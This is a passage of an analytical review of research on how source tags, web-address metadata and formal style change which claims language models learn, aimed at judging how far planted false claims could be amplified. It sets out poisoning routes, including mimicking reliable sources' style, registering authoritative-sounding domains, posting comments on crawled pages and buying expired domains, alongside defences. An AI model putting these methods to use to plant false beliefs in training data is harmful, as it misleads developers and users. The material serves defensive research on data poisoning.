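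It also matters that the other documents contradicted the false definitions only indirectly. No document stated that xyz was not Cleopatra. One document defined xyz as Cleopatra, while others implied that xyz was, for instance, a man who died in the nineteenth century. To identify the right person, the model would have had to infer a name from a handful of facts. In the basic experiment, it never produced the name that fitted the questions for aliases with false definitions. The definition was therefore the only document that gave the model a usable answer to "Who is xyz?", and a planted claim that has to compete with explicit statements of the truth could do much worse.

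### How far the effect extends

Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a range of models and tasks, mainly to find out whether the effect was limited to one set-up. The effect also appeared in other set-ups, although it weakened or vanished under some conditions.

Larger Pythia models showed a stronger effect than smaller ones. This is not surprising, because the experiment relies on knowledge from pre-training. A model can detect that a definition naming Socrates fits badly with an answer placing the alias in the United Kingdom only if it has learned that Socrates did not live there. The trend therefore does not show that larger models are inherently more sensitive to labels. They may just have been better at identifying which definitions were true.

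The effect also appeared in Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and in the larger models of GPT-Neo, another open family. A second data set replaced the famous people with 6,900 films, books and other creative works and contained four questions about each. Pythia's results were similar, with a smaller gap on the ordinary questions. Only the largest GPT-Neo model showed the effect on this harder material.

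Results were weaker for T5, a model with a different architecture that reads an input and then writes a separate output. With two-stage training, the effect appeared for the famous people but not for the creative works. In the 2023 version, Krasheninnikov and colleagues report that joint training produced it for both. In the appendix to the 2024 version, they describe it as only seemingly present with joint training, because the model's accuracy was falling as training went on. T5 also almost never answered direct questions about names correctly, the test on which Pythia had shown the larger gap.

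The effect depended on the order of words in the definitions, which was normally tag, alias, name. When the experimenters tried all six possible orders, the effect appeared on the direct questions only when the name came last. This matches the finding that a model fine-tuned on "X is the mayor of Y" cannot answer "Who is the mayor of Y?" If the name comes before the alias, the model learns to go from Darwin to bgn, which does not help when a question starts from bgn. A trusted label can therefore add influence only to a statement that the model can already use.

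The gap between the tags also varied with batch size, the number of documents a model processes before each adjustment to its weights. The standard experiment used 256. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained Pythia on larger batches, the gap shrank, and with about 16,000 documents per batch, essentially the whole training set, it nearly disappeared. The model's accuracy also fell on every other measure, which makes the result hard to interpret. In a smaller Pythia model, the trend may have started to reverse at the smallest batch size, 32. These runs also don't show whether the gap depends on the absolute size of the batch or on its share of the training data, and the two would lead to very different predictions for pre-training.

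Two further experiments did not use pre-trained language models. In one, the group trained a small network from scratch on an artificial language in which each of 8,000 aliases stood for a whole number from 0 to 99. A definition might read "Define xyz 42", and a question listed eight numbers and asked whether the number for xyz was among them. In the first stage, the network saw 12 questions for each alias, half with the answer yes and half no. The two-stage procedure produced the same effect, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues call weak but very statistically significant over 50 repetitions.

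Labels stopped mattering in this toy task when the experimenters gave the network more training questions for each alias. Its accuracy on unseen questions could then easily reach 99%, but true definitions no longer helped it in either stage, apparently because it could work out the numbers from the questions alone. If a network does not need definitions, training does not push it to learn which ones to use. Something similar could happen with a large web collection, where most well-known facts appear in so many documents that no single kind of source is essential, though nobody has tested this with the same design.

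The other experiment used images. Each alias was a three-by-three grid of handwritten digits, and its meaning was a grid of nine letters, each A or B. A row of black and white squares at the top of the image served as the tag. A definition showed the network the digits and required all nine letters, while a question highlighted one digit and required only the letter for that position. After joint training, an image-recognition network did much better on new grids whose definitions had the trusted pattern. The effect appeared only with about 50 or more aliases in the training data and grew with their number. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this set-up "somewhat contrived". Still, the result makes it unlikely that the effect depends entirely on language or on anything a model has read about trustworthy sources.

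### Two invented news sources

In the tag experiments, each alias had only one definition, so the two labels never appeared on conflicting definitions of the same alias. Berglund and colleagues tested conflicting claims in 2023, in the study where they taught GPT-3 about invented chatbots such as Pangolin. They cite the Cambridge group's work as closely related and took the term "out-of-context" from it.

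Berglund and colleagues used training data that described 60 invented chatbots. Two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, each described every chatbot and disagreed about what it did. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions that named no source and agreed with one of the two. A source's reliability was defined as the share of these unattributed descriptions that matched it. If TechNews was 75% reliable, BusinessNews was 25% reliable, and the chatbots that each source was right about were chosen at random.

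The remaining 20 chatbots had no unattributed descriptions, so the model could use only the sources' records elsewhere to choose between the two conflicting reports on each chatbot. After fine-tuning the largest GPT-3 model, the researchers asked it what each of the 20 chatbots did and counted how often the answer matched TechNews's report.

| Reliability of TechNews | Reliability of BusinessNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
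|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

The figures are averages over five fine-tuning runs. The standard deviation between runs was 7 percentage points in the last row, 6 in the row above it, and 2 or less in the other two.

The third row is the most informative. TechNews was right about three chatbots in four, so a model that followed it in proportion to its record would have done so 75% of the time. GPT-3 did so 92% of the time, which is close to always following the better source. This pattern favours an imitator more than gradual weighting would. When two documents conflict, an imitator can win nearly every time with the label of a source that has a mediocre record, as long as the other source's record is worse.

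In the last row neither source is more reliable, so a model with no preference should match TechNews in about half of its answers. The observed 60% may be noise, since with 20 test chatbots it means 12 matches instead of the expected 10. It could also reflect a slight bias towards TechNews from GPT-3's pre-training, because a technology publication sounds like an authority on chatbots. Berglund and colleagues did not test this by swapping the names. If the bias is real, the name may also contribute to the effect in the other rows, but it cannot explain most of the rise from 60% to over 90%.

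These figures measure only how well the model recalled a description. Berglund and colleagues also ran some early tests in which the model had to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable source described, but the results were inconclusive. The experiment therefore shows less about what GPT-3 had internalized than its high percentages suggest.

In both designs, the label had little or no effect when it was right half the time and a strong effect when it was right 90% or 95% of the time. This is hard to explain unless the models learned from the training data how often each label was right, because the Cambridge tags were random strings and the two news sources did not exist.

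### What the two designs leave out

Both experiments used far clearer cues than a web page offers. The label came directly before every statement and was always spelled the same way, and nothing else distinguished the good source from the bad one. By contrast, the tone of an encyclopedia extends over a whole page and varies from one page to the next. Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the definitions slightly closer to ordinary language by rewording them as "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra", still with a tag in front, and the effect persisted.

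They also tested a cue that the model already understood. They skipped the first stage and trained the model on definitions in which the words "is" and "is not" replaced the two tags. Direct questions about names showed that the model had learned more from the "is" statements, but questions about attributes, such as the country where a person had lived, showed no such advantage. On attribute questions, a cue with an obvious meaning from pre-training was thus less effective than a random string whose reliability the model had learned in the first stage. The signs of reliability that a model has picked up from the web may therefore not work as well as labels from a purpose-built first stage.

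The training data were just as artificial. The first stage consisted of one-line documents about a few thousand people, and the model trained on all of them 20 times. Every definition had one of the tags, and each tag's record of reliability came from the same kind of statement that the second stage tested. Neither experiment tested whether a source's record on one subject gives it influence on another. For example, an encyclopedia's accuracy about Roman emperors may or may not make a model more likely to adopt its claim about a new medicine. The claims were also about aliases and chatbots that did not exist before the experiments, so nothing the models had already learned contradicted them. A 2025 test with realistic documents addressed some of these gaps.

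Neither experiment included an adversary. The false definitions paired an alias with the wrong person, and nobody chose them for being plausible, useful to someone or hard to check. The labels were perfect copies that took no effort to make, which favours an imitator. But a real imitator could choose subjects on which reliable sources have written little, and could add more documents if the first ones had no effect. The design also fixed the number of planted documents at one definition per alias, so these experiments cannot show how many plain documents it would take to match the influence of a single well-labelled one.

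## Explanations of why labels change what is learned

In the second stage of the tag experiment, the model learned more from one tag than from the other, although this brought no benefit. In their 2024 thread, Krasheninnikov and colleagues write that they are "still not sure" why, and they discuss three possible explanations. The tag might change how much learning a definition affects the answers. The model might store every definition but retrieve only those with the trusted tag. Or the tags might have come to mean "is" and "is not". Which explanation is correct affects whether a planted claim would keep its influence after the source it imitated stopped being reliable.

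### Updates that spread to the answers

To learn from a text, the training algorithm first computes a *gradient*, a list of numbers that gives, for each weight, how much the model's error on the text would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction. The model uses the same weights for all texts, so a step that reduces the error on the definition "bgn Darwin" can also change the error on the question and answer "What did bgn do? Scientist". If the gradients for the two texts point in similar directions, the step reduces both errors. If they are unrelated, the model can memorize the definition without getting better at answering the question.

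Let $g_d$ be the gradient of a definition and $g_q$ the gradient of a related question with its answer. For a small step of size $\eta$, the error on the question, $L_q$, changes by about

$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta \, \lVert g_d \rVert \, \lVert g_q \rVert \cos(g_d, g_q) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \cos(g_d, g_q) = \frac{g_d \cdot g_q}{\lVert g_d \rVert \, \lVert g_q \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a gradient. The cosine similarity is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose a model has only two weights and the definition's gradient is (1, 0). If a question's gradient is (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6, and a training step of 0.1 on the definition lowers the question's error by about 0.06. If the question's gradient is (0, 1) instead, the cosine is 0 and the same step barely changes the error.

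According to the *gradient alignment* hypothesis, the first stage of training leaves the model in a state where definitions with the trusted tag are better aligned with the related questions than definitions with the distrusted tag are. Training on "bgn Darwin" then shifts the answers about bgn as a side effect. To check this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues took models that had finished the first stage but not begun the second, and averaged the cosine over the second-stage aliases:

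$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\big(\nabla \text{Def}_i,\ \nabla \text{QA}_{i,j}\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of aliases, $k$ is the number of questions about each, and $\nabla$ is the gradient. Over ten repetitions, the average was higher for the trusted tag. The paper plots this gap but does not give its size. The models had not yet trained on any of these definitions or questions, so the gap reflects what they had already learned about the tags.

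This explanation is incomplete. If trusted definitions improve the answers more, the formula more or less requires their gradients to be better aligned or longer. The formula doesn't explain why the first stage had this result.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that gradient alignment could be a side effect of training on small random batches of documents. Smith and colleagues showed in 2021 that such training favours weights for which the gradients vary little between batches. Aligning a true definition with its questions does no harm, since learning that xyz is Cleopatra helps the model answer questions about xyz. Aligning a false definition would push the model towards wrong answers. Training might therefore align the true definitions but not the false ones. MAML, a method that deliberately trains networks to learn new tasks quickly, is a precedent. Nichol and colleagues argued in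 2018 that gradient alignment is the key ingredient of MAML, and that several ordinary training steps in a row have a similar effect.

One measurement fits this account less well. The variation that Smith and colleagues analysed depends on the squared distance between gradients, and for the second-stage aliases that distance was no smaller with the trusted tag and possibly larger. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think this is because trusted definitions had longer gradients. For example, two gradients of length 1 with a cosine of 0.1 have a squared distance of 1.8, while two of length 1.5 with a cosine of 0.2 have a squared distance of 3.6, even though they are better aligned. This is only a mild objection, because the squared distance was smaller with the trusted tag for the first-stage aliases, on which the side effect would act directly.

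The theory also predicts that the side effect weakens in inverse proportion to batch size. The gap between the tags shrank with larger batches, but overall accuracy also fell, and a model that learns less from all definitions will show a smaller gap even if the tag matters as much as before. If accuracies of 40% and 30% fell to 8% and 6%, for instance, the gap would shrink from 10 points to 2 while the ratio stayed the same. The possible reversal at the smallest batch size would count against the theory, which predicts the largest effect there. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that alignment is probably part of the mechanism, but they don't know whether small batches cause it.

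### Storing every definition and fetching some

The alignment measurements are also compatible with the *selective retrieval* hypothesis, which is that the model stores all the definitions in its weights but keeps those with different tags in slightly different places. During the first stage, it learns to retrieve from the place that holds trusted definitions, because those definitions help it answer the training questions. New definitions with the trusted tag are stored in the same place, so the model retrieves them as well. Such a model would also show aligned gradients, since its answers would depend on the weights that trusted definitions change. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that both hypotheses could be true, with one explaining why training produces the effect and the other explaining how the weights implement it.

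If the model uses or ignores a definition according to its tag, some trace of the tag should be present while it answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for this trace with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take as input a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They trained the probes on activations from test questions and evaluated them on aliases the probes had not seen. One probe predicted whether the training data defined the alias, and another predicted which tag the definition had. Guessing would be right half the time. Both probes failed when the definitions had the usual order of tag, alias and name, but succeeded when the order was alias, tag and name.

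The direction of learning probably matters, as in the mayor example. When the tag follows the alias, as in "xyz qwerty Cleopatra", the model learns to predict the tag from the alias, so a later question about xyz can lead it to partly recall "qwerty". When the tag comes first, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", the model never has to make that prediction. The trusted tag increased learning in both orders, so its influence does not seem to require the model to recall the tag when it answers.

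The probe's failure is only some evidence that the model does not use the tag, because a linear probe detects only what a weighted sum of the activations can reveal, and the tag might be present in a nonlinear form. Even a successful probe would not have proved that the model uses the tag. Two later studies, however, make the failure somewhat stronger evidence.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, showed that linear probes can also recover when a model last encountered a subject in training. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of questions about famous people under aliases, one set after another. Probes distinguished aliases in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy. After 30 further passes through all the data in mixed order, accuracy was still about 63%, against 50% for guessing. With extra fine-tuning, a model trained on two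 sets could itself report which set a held-out alias came from, with about 80% accuracy. Since probes can detect training history in a similar set-up, it is less likely that probes missed the tag because they were too crude.

The other study, *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026), replaced the answers to familiar questions with random animal names. It then tested whether a model that had learned "crab" for Paris would also give "crab" for Munich, a city with the same original answer. Across eleven models and 70 kinds of fact, models generalized better from facts that a linear probe could read before fine-tuning. Models did not generalize at all from some facts they could recall. This is a correlation, and it concerns knowledge from pre-training, but it suggests that linear readability is a reasonable guide to whether a model can use information.

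In their thread, Krasheninnikov and colleagues call selective retrieval "wrong / incomplete as stated". A revised version might be right, in which the model always fetches from the place where trusted definitions are stored, without checking any tag, and gets random noise if the alias has no trusted definition. They find this plausible, but it is unclear why a probe could not then distinguish noise from a real definition.

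### Tags that come to mean "is" and "is not"

The most intuitive explanation is that the tags acquired meanings. After the first stage, one tag might mean something like "is" and the other "is not". The model would then learn in the second stage that bgn is Darwin and qwe is not Curie, which would explain why it calls only bgn a scientist.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider this a useful interpretation but not an explanation, because it would not have let anyone predict the result. Neither stage directly rewards the model for applying a tag's meaning to aliases that have no questions. A model could interpret both tags perfectly when they appear in its prompt and still learn equally from both kinds of definition.

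Their check with the actual words "is" and "is not" gives the idea mixed support. If the tags simply stood in for these words, the words should have worked at least as well. But the words gave no advantage on questions about attributes, while the random tags did. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the model in this check had skipped the first stage, so it had no practice using definitions to answer questions about attributes.

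*Out-of-Context Abduction* offers the interpretation that the model infers how reliable a source is. This is incomplete in a similar way, because it describes what the model has learned about a source but not how this knowledge changes the effect of later documents.

The unfamiliar third tag is a problem for all three explanations. It outperformed the trusted tag on direct questions about names, even though it had no learned meaning, no history of agreeing with answers and no established place in storage.

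Labels might also help a model without conveying anything about reliability. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) proposes two preliminary hypotheses about why labeling training documents with their web addresses helps. The model may learn to prioritize useful sources, or the labels may only help it group documents, without teaching it which groups are good. The second hypothesis cannot explain the tag experiment, because both tags grouped the definitions equally well and differed only in their records of reliability. But it could explain much of the effect of web addresses in pre-training, in which case an imitator would gain little by copying one.

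### What the explanations imply for an imitator

The predictions in this part are inferences from the proposed mechanisms, and nobody has tested them on planted claims.

A language model predicts each word from the words before it, so a cue that follows a claim cannot affect how the model predicts the claim's words, or the part of the gradient that comes from them. If gradient alignment is the main mechanism, an encyclopedic heading should strengthen the claims below it, while a reference list at the bottom of the page should have little effect on the claims above it. A late cue could have more effect under selective retrieval, because the model could learn to associate it with the claim and use that association when it answers. If the cue works through its meaning, its effect may depend on whether it is part of the sentence, as "not" is, or in a separate note.

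Some evidence suggests that cues have a weaker effect when they come after the text they label. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the tag at the end, after the alias and the name, the trusted tag still gave an advantage on questions about attributes, which was smaller than in the usual order but statistically significant ($p \approx 5 \times 10^{-8}$). They found no significant effect on direct questions about names. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found a similar pattern in pre-training, although it measured general performance rather than belief in particular claims. A model trained with detailed labels before each document needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without labels, while a model trained with labels after each document needed 80 billion.

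If gradient alignment is the explanation, a page that partly imitates a reliable source would probably get part of the benefit. A page with an encyclopedia's tone but no references produces many of the same activations as a real entry, so its gradient should partly resemble a real entry's. Selective retrieval could produce a sharper boundary, if a page's claims either are stored where the model retrieves from or are not. On the learned-meaning account, even a cue in quite different words could work if the model treated it as a sign of accuracy. Jia and Wu's model did follow star ratings after training on reward tags, but the ratings were in the prompt.

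The explanations differ most on what happens if the model later learns that a source is unreliable. Under gradient alignment, the cue matters only while the model is training on the claim. Later evidence against the source would make the model learn less from that source's next documents, but removing what the weights already contain would take training on text that contradicts the claim. If the model instead selects which learned claims to retrieve when it answers, discrediting the source could weaken everything learned from it at once, including what was true. The failed probes support the gradient alignment prediction, at least for cues that come before the claim, so an imitator might only have to seem reliable until the model has trained on the planted text.

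Adding a third stage to the tag experiment could test this. It would contain new aliases for which the trusted tag was always wrong, and the experimenters would check whether the second-stage definitions lost influence. They would need a comparison model whose third stage kept the tag accurate, because any further training can weaken what a model learned earlier.

Other traces of where a claim came from may not help much. In their study of training order, Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the possibility that a model that finds one inserted belief could identify others inserted at the same time. But the trace they found is tied mostly to the subject of a claim rather than to the claim itself. When every alias appeared in both of two training stages, with different questions in each, probes could tell which stage a question came from only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed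 even that signal. Developers could also train a model with source tags, as *DebugLM* (2026) describes, so that it can report which dataset a response came from. They could then correct that dataset's influence without retraining. But the tags identify whole datasets, so an imitator's page in a large web collection would presumably share its tag with millions of honest pages.

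## Pre-training with the source written into each document

Developers usually know the web address of each page they collect, but they normally leave it out of the training text. Several research groups have tried including it, so that a Wikipedia article begins with "en.wikipedia.org". If models give some sources more weight than others, an address should be a much clearer cue than tone or layout. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether adding addresses makes training more efficient, so their results bear only indirectly on planted claims.

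### Useful biographies and junk biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, an early study using artificial text, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained networks from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, in templated sentences. Since nearly all the facts were random, they could calculate from a network's accuracy how many bits it must have stored. Networks stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

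Allen-Zhu and Li then diluted the training text with "junk". One eighth of the text still consisted of "useful" biographies, and each of those people appeared 100 times, as before. The other seven eighths consisted of biographies from a pool of 100 million people, so large that each person appeared about once, if at all. The network learned practically nothing from the junk, yet the junk severely slowed its learning of the useful biographies. It stored about a twentieth as much of the useful information as a network trained without junk. More repetition made up most of the difference. With 1,000 exposures to each useful fact, the network stored 1.3 times less than the junk-free network had stored after 100.

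Adding the same special token to the start of every useful biography took far fewer resources. With 100 exposures, the loss shrank from 20-fold to about 2-fold. For example, if a network trained without junk stored 100 units of knowledge, the junk would cut this to 5 and the token would raise it to about 50. With 300 exposures and the token, the loss disappeared. Nobody had told the network which biographies were worth learning. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that a model can discover by itself which web domains are rich in knowledge and give them priority.

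But "useful" here means often repeated, whether true or false. The junk biographies had the same format as the others and were no less accurate, since nothing in this invented world contradicted them. When the junk covered only 1,000 people, so that their biographies recurred constantly, it did no harm even without the token. This standard would classify a falsehood published a hundred times as useful and an accurate page about an obscure village as junk.

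Allen-Zhu and Li mention in a footnote that putting a token on the junk biographies instead of the good ones works as well. Apparently the network needed only some way to tell the two kinds of text apart. If developers marked junk this way, a planted claim might benefit just by lacking the mark. The experiment does not show whether the token would help a claim that appears only once or twice, because every biography with the token described a person who appeared in the training data at least 100 times.

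### Real addresses on real pages

In January 2025, *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* applied the idea to ordinary web text. Its method, called MeCo, puts the domain name before each document for the first 90% of training. The remaining 10%, the "cooldown", uses plain documents, because people do not begin their questions with a domain name. On ten standard tests with no domain names in the questions, a model trained with domain names throughout averaged 50.3 points, a model trained without them averaged 55.7, and one trained with MeCo averaged 56.7.

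Two later studies by a group at the Swiss university EPFL used the full address of each page and spread the unlabelled tenth of the documents throughout training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, May 2025) compared addresses with labels for quality and topic. *Beyond URLs* extended the comparison to more detailed labels in November.

| Study | Model and training text | Average score without addresses | Average score with addresses | Training text saved for the same score |
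|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* | 1.6 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 55.7 | 56.7 | 33% |
| Fan and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 46.7 | 47.8 | 40% |
| *Beyond URLs* | 1.5 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 46.7 | 47.7 | 40% |

The MeCo scores come from a different set of tests, so scores can only be compared within a row. A gain of about one point is modest, but matching it by training on plain text would take much more data. The MeCo paper also reports gains in models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, with one training run for each.

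The three rows are not fully independent, because the EPFL studies share a data set and an unlabelled baseline. When Fan and colleagues tried the MeCo recipe on their own data, the average was 46.7, no better than without addresses. They suggest that differences in data, model and test software may explain this. The benefit of addresses therefore seems real, but it depends on details that nobody has identified.

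### Grouping a site's pages or trusting the site

A model could score higher because it learned more from accurate sites, or because the labels helped it organize what it read. In a control experiment, the MeCo researchers replaced each domain name with a random string, so that all pages from en.wikipedia.org began with the same meaningless code. The average score was 56.7, the same as with real domain names. Short topic labels written by a language model, such as "gaming forum", gave 56.6. The researchers infer that labels help by grouping related documents, which a model can use without trusting any of the groups.

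The hashed addresses show that the gain doesn't depend on recognizing a site's name, but they don't rule out that the model learns to trust some sources more than others. A code such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0" has no meaning at first, but the random-string tags in the Cambridge experiments also started without meaning and gained influence from their track record. A model could likewise learn that the pages under one code agree with the rest of its data.

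Other comparisons make grouping the more likely explanation for most of the gain. One MeCo experiment kept only the most common 2% of addresses, each with more than about 100 documents, and replaced the rest with "unknown". The kept addresses covered 65% of the text, but the gain was smaller than with all addresses. A site with a few dozen pages gives a model little evidence of its reliability, so rare addresses probably help in some other way.

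Explicit quality labels are also informative. If the benefit came from knowing which documents are good, a quality score should work at least as well as an address. Fan and colleagues found that it did not help at all, with an average of 46.6. Their scores had only three values, though, because the data set had already excluded every page that scored below 3 out of 5. With scores about ten times finer, *Beyond URLs* reports an average of 47.3. Detailed topic labels also reached 47.3, while broad ones stayed at 46.7. The level of detail thus seems to matter more than whether a label describes quality. (Even the quality scores measure educational value, which a well-written falsehood can have.)

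A web address also carries information unrelated to reliability. In the corpus used for *MAPLE* (2026), a study of models that adapt their answers to the reader's country, 42.7% of addresses contained a country code. The last part of an address often summarizes the page, and a model can copy words from it when predicting the text. *Beyond URLs* tested the parts separately and found averages of 47.2 for the domain name alone and 46.9 for the rest of the address. Only the domain name identifies the publisher, so the publisher's name by itself accounted for at most about half a point of the one-point gain. Even five blank tokens produced an average of 47.1, although they were identical for every document and so couldn't be used to group documents.

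None of these studies planted false claims under a trusted address. They measured scores on general tests, which can rise without any change in how strongly a model believes a particular page. To test for amplification, experimenters would plant the same false claim under an address with an accurate record, under one with a poor record, and with no address, then compare belief rates on questions that mention no address. If they hashed the addresses, any difference would have to come from the records rather than the names.

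### Labels from the pipeline and cues from the author

Even if trusted addresses do amplify claims, an imitator may be unable to use them. The software that collects a web page records its address, and the developer's *pipeline*, the series of programs that turns web pages into training data, can attach that address as a label. The page's author doesn't control this label. If someone writes "Source: en.wikipedia.org" at the top of a forum post, the resulting document begins with the forum's address, followed by the false line. To get Wikipedia's label, the author has to publish on Wikipedia or take over its address.

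Anyone can type the cues inside a text, so they rarely meet Spence's condition for an informative signal, which is that it must be harder for impostors to send than for honest senders. The label of a well-edited site can meet this condition.

This makes pipeline labels a plausible defence. A developer could let the model learn which web addresses have a record of reliability. A planted document that only imitated a reliable source's style would still be labelled with its own address, which would be the most informative cue. Labels like these are already in use for another purpose. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large openly available model, describes adding the content type, language, domain and source to the start of every pre-training example to make learning more efficient.

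The format of the label affects whether a page's author can forge it. MeCo writes the label as ordinary text, the word "URL" followed by the domain name, so a page could contain a convincing copy just below the real one. Fan and colleagues enclose the label between two special tokens that they added to the model's vocabulary. A page's author cannot forge these tokens as long as the pipeline never converts text from a page into them.

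Labels might also make a model less responsive to borrowed style. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on sentences from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five two-way choices. For some models, half of the training sentences began with a label that revealed some or all of the choices. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled sentence to complete. Given only five symbols, a model trained without labels produced a grammatical sentence 81% of the time, compared with 7% for a model whose labels had revealed three of the choices and 0% for one whose labels had revealed all five. Given 25 symbols, the two labelled models did slightly better than the unlabelled one.

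The labelled models had become worse at working out from a short text which grammar had produced it. Similarly, a model that always sees a page's address first may rely less on the page's tone, so an imitator would gain less from copying a reliable source's tone. This is an extrapolation from toy grammars. But text in a prompt usually has no pipeline label, and a model that has relied on labels might judge a short passage there less well. Fan and colleagues' results on real text fit this pattern. Addresses raised the average score by 1.1 points when five worked examples preceded each question, but by only 0.2 points when there were none.

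Another advantage is that an address belongs to one site, while millions of pages share an encyclopedic tone. For the ideal learner described earlier, 250 detected falsehoods lowered the weight of a cue only from 2.94 to 2.54, because 10,000 documents shared it. Suppose that the cue is instead the address of a site with 1,000 documents, of which 950 are right. The same 250 falsehoods now lower its weight to

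$$\ln\frac{950}{300} \approx 1.15$$

The damage to the imitated source is larger, but anyone who wants to keep exploiting that source also loses more. Other sites keep their influence. As before, this works only for falsehoods that other documents contradict.

Readable addresses may make an easier trick possible, which is to invent an address that sounds reliable. Models trained with MeCo responded to names they had probably never seen. When researchers put an address chosen for each test before the questions, including invented ones such as "factquizmaster.com", the average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2. The same addresses changed the ordinary model's average by 0.1 points. On common-sense questions without worked examples, the score was 60.9 with the address of a real trivia site and 53.6 with 4chan's.

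Those effects came from addresses in the prompt, and no one has checked whether an authoritative-sounding name also makes a model learn more from a page during training. If it does, an attacker could register such a name, which would be much easier than getting text onto a trusted site. Hashing the addresses would remove the resemblance to trusted names, apparently without lowering test scores. But a page with a new code might still have influence, because an unfamiliar tag sometimes did better than the trusted one in the Cambridge experiments.

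### Sites where outsiders can write

A pipeline label identifies where a text appeared, but the site's owner may not have written it. Volunteers write Wikipedia, for example, and many ordinary pages publish readers' comments. Graf and colleagues detected comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. They then simulated posting false or manipulative comments on such pages. About 72% of the comments remained after the pages were converted to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters of one openly documented pipeline. Multiplying the three percentages gives an inclusion rate of 0.13% of crawled pages.

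That is a small share, but Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in the same training set. The estimate may be too high, because some sites have protections against automated posting that are not visible on the page. Other pipelines may also filter differently. Graf and colleagues did not test source labels. Adding labels to such a pipeline would make the problem worse in one respect, because a comment below a newspaper article would carry the newspaper's label.

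The filters have the same weakness, because they evaluate an article and its comments as a single document. Graf and colleagues propose that developers remove comments or filter them separately, and that they give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. A labelling scheme could go further and give comments their own label. False comments would then damage the record of the newspaper's comment section but not that of its articles.

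Platforms that host many authors are harder to handle, because careful and careless writers share one domain name. The full address can distinguish between them, but many sites build the end of it from the page's title, which the author chooses, so this part of the label is again text that anyone can write.

A domain can also change owners. Graf and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Carlini and colleagues, which showed that attackers could buy expired domains that released data sets still listed as sources. The buyer gets the genuine address and any reputation the previous owner's pages had earned. A developer could limit this by adding the collection date to the label or by giving a domain a new code when it changes hands. Carlini and colleagues also exploited Wikipedia edits. These do not change the address or owner, so the developer would have to check the page's revision history or wait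 for editors to remove the false text.

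## Credible style and named institutions in training documents

Imitators control a text's tone, its spelling, and the people and institutions it mentions, even when they cannot choose the address that a pipeline records. The evidence seems to conflict on whether these cues change what a model learns. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found that models favour formal text when training documents disagree. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that citing famous institutions did not help make a model believe a false claim.

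### Newspapers against novels

Li and colleagues invented 1,000 people and gave each one a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. They then gave each person a second set of facts that contradicted the first on all five points. They used GPT-4 to write 50 templates in each of several styles, then filled them in so that a person's two sets of facts always appeared in different styles. For example, five newspaper-style texts might give Olivia Hamilton's birthplace as Nanjing, while five novel-style texts, one of them beginning "Once upon a time", give it as Paris.

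They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the whole mixture, with five passes through the data. To see which version had won, they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to two short sentences, one placing her birth in Nanjing and one in Paris. The *preference score* of style $A$ over style $B$ is the share of such pairs in which the sentence from $A$ is more probable:

$$Pr(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(p(s_A) > p(s_B)\big)$$

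Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two sentences in a pair, and the term in the sum is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 50% means no preference.

| Favoured version | Rival version | All five facts | Birth date only | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 59.9% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 56.5% |
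| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 55.0% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 55.7% |

Newspaper and scientific styles were about equally strong, and social media and novels were about equal to each other. When ten styles all made conflicting claims about the same people, the more formal ones, including textbooks and Wikipedia, again did better.

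These scores give a rough estimate of how much a newspaper disguise amplifies a contested claim. Suppose five planted documents make a false claim and five newspaper-style documents make the true one. If the planted documents look like social media posts, the false claim wins about 39% of the time. If they look like newspaper articles instead, neither side has an advantage and the figure should be 50%, so the disguise adds about 11 percentage points. For the ideal learner in the invented collection, disguise added 43 points when one genuine marked document opposed one planted document, so the natural cue seems to be much weaker. Even the 11 points may overstate the effect on answers, because a sentence counts as winning a pair even if it is only slightly more probable.

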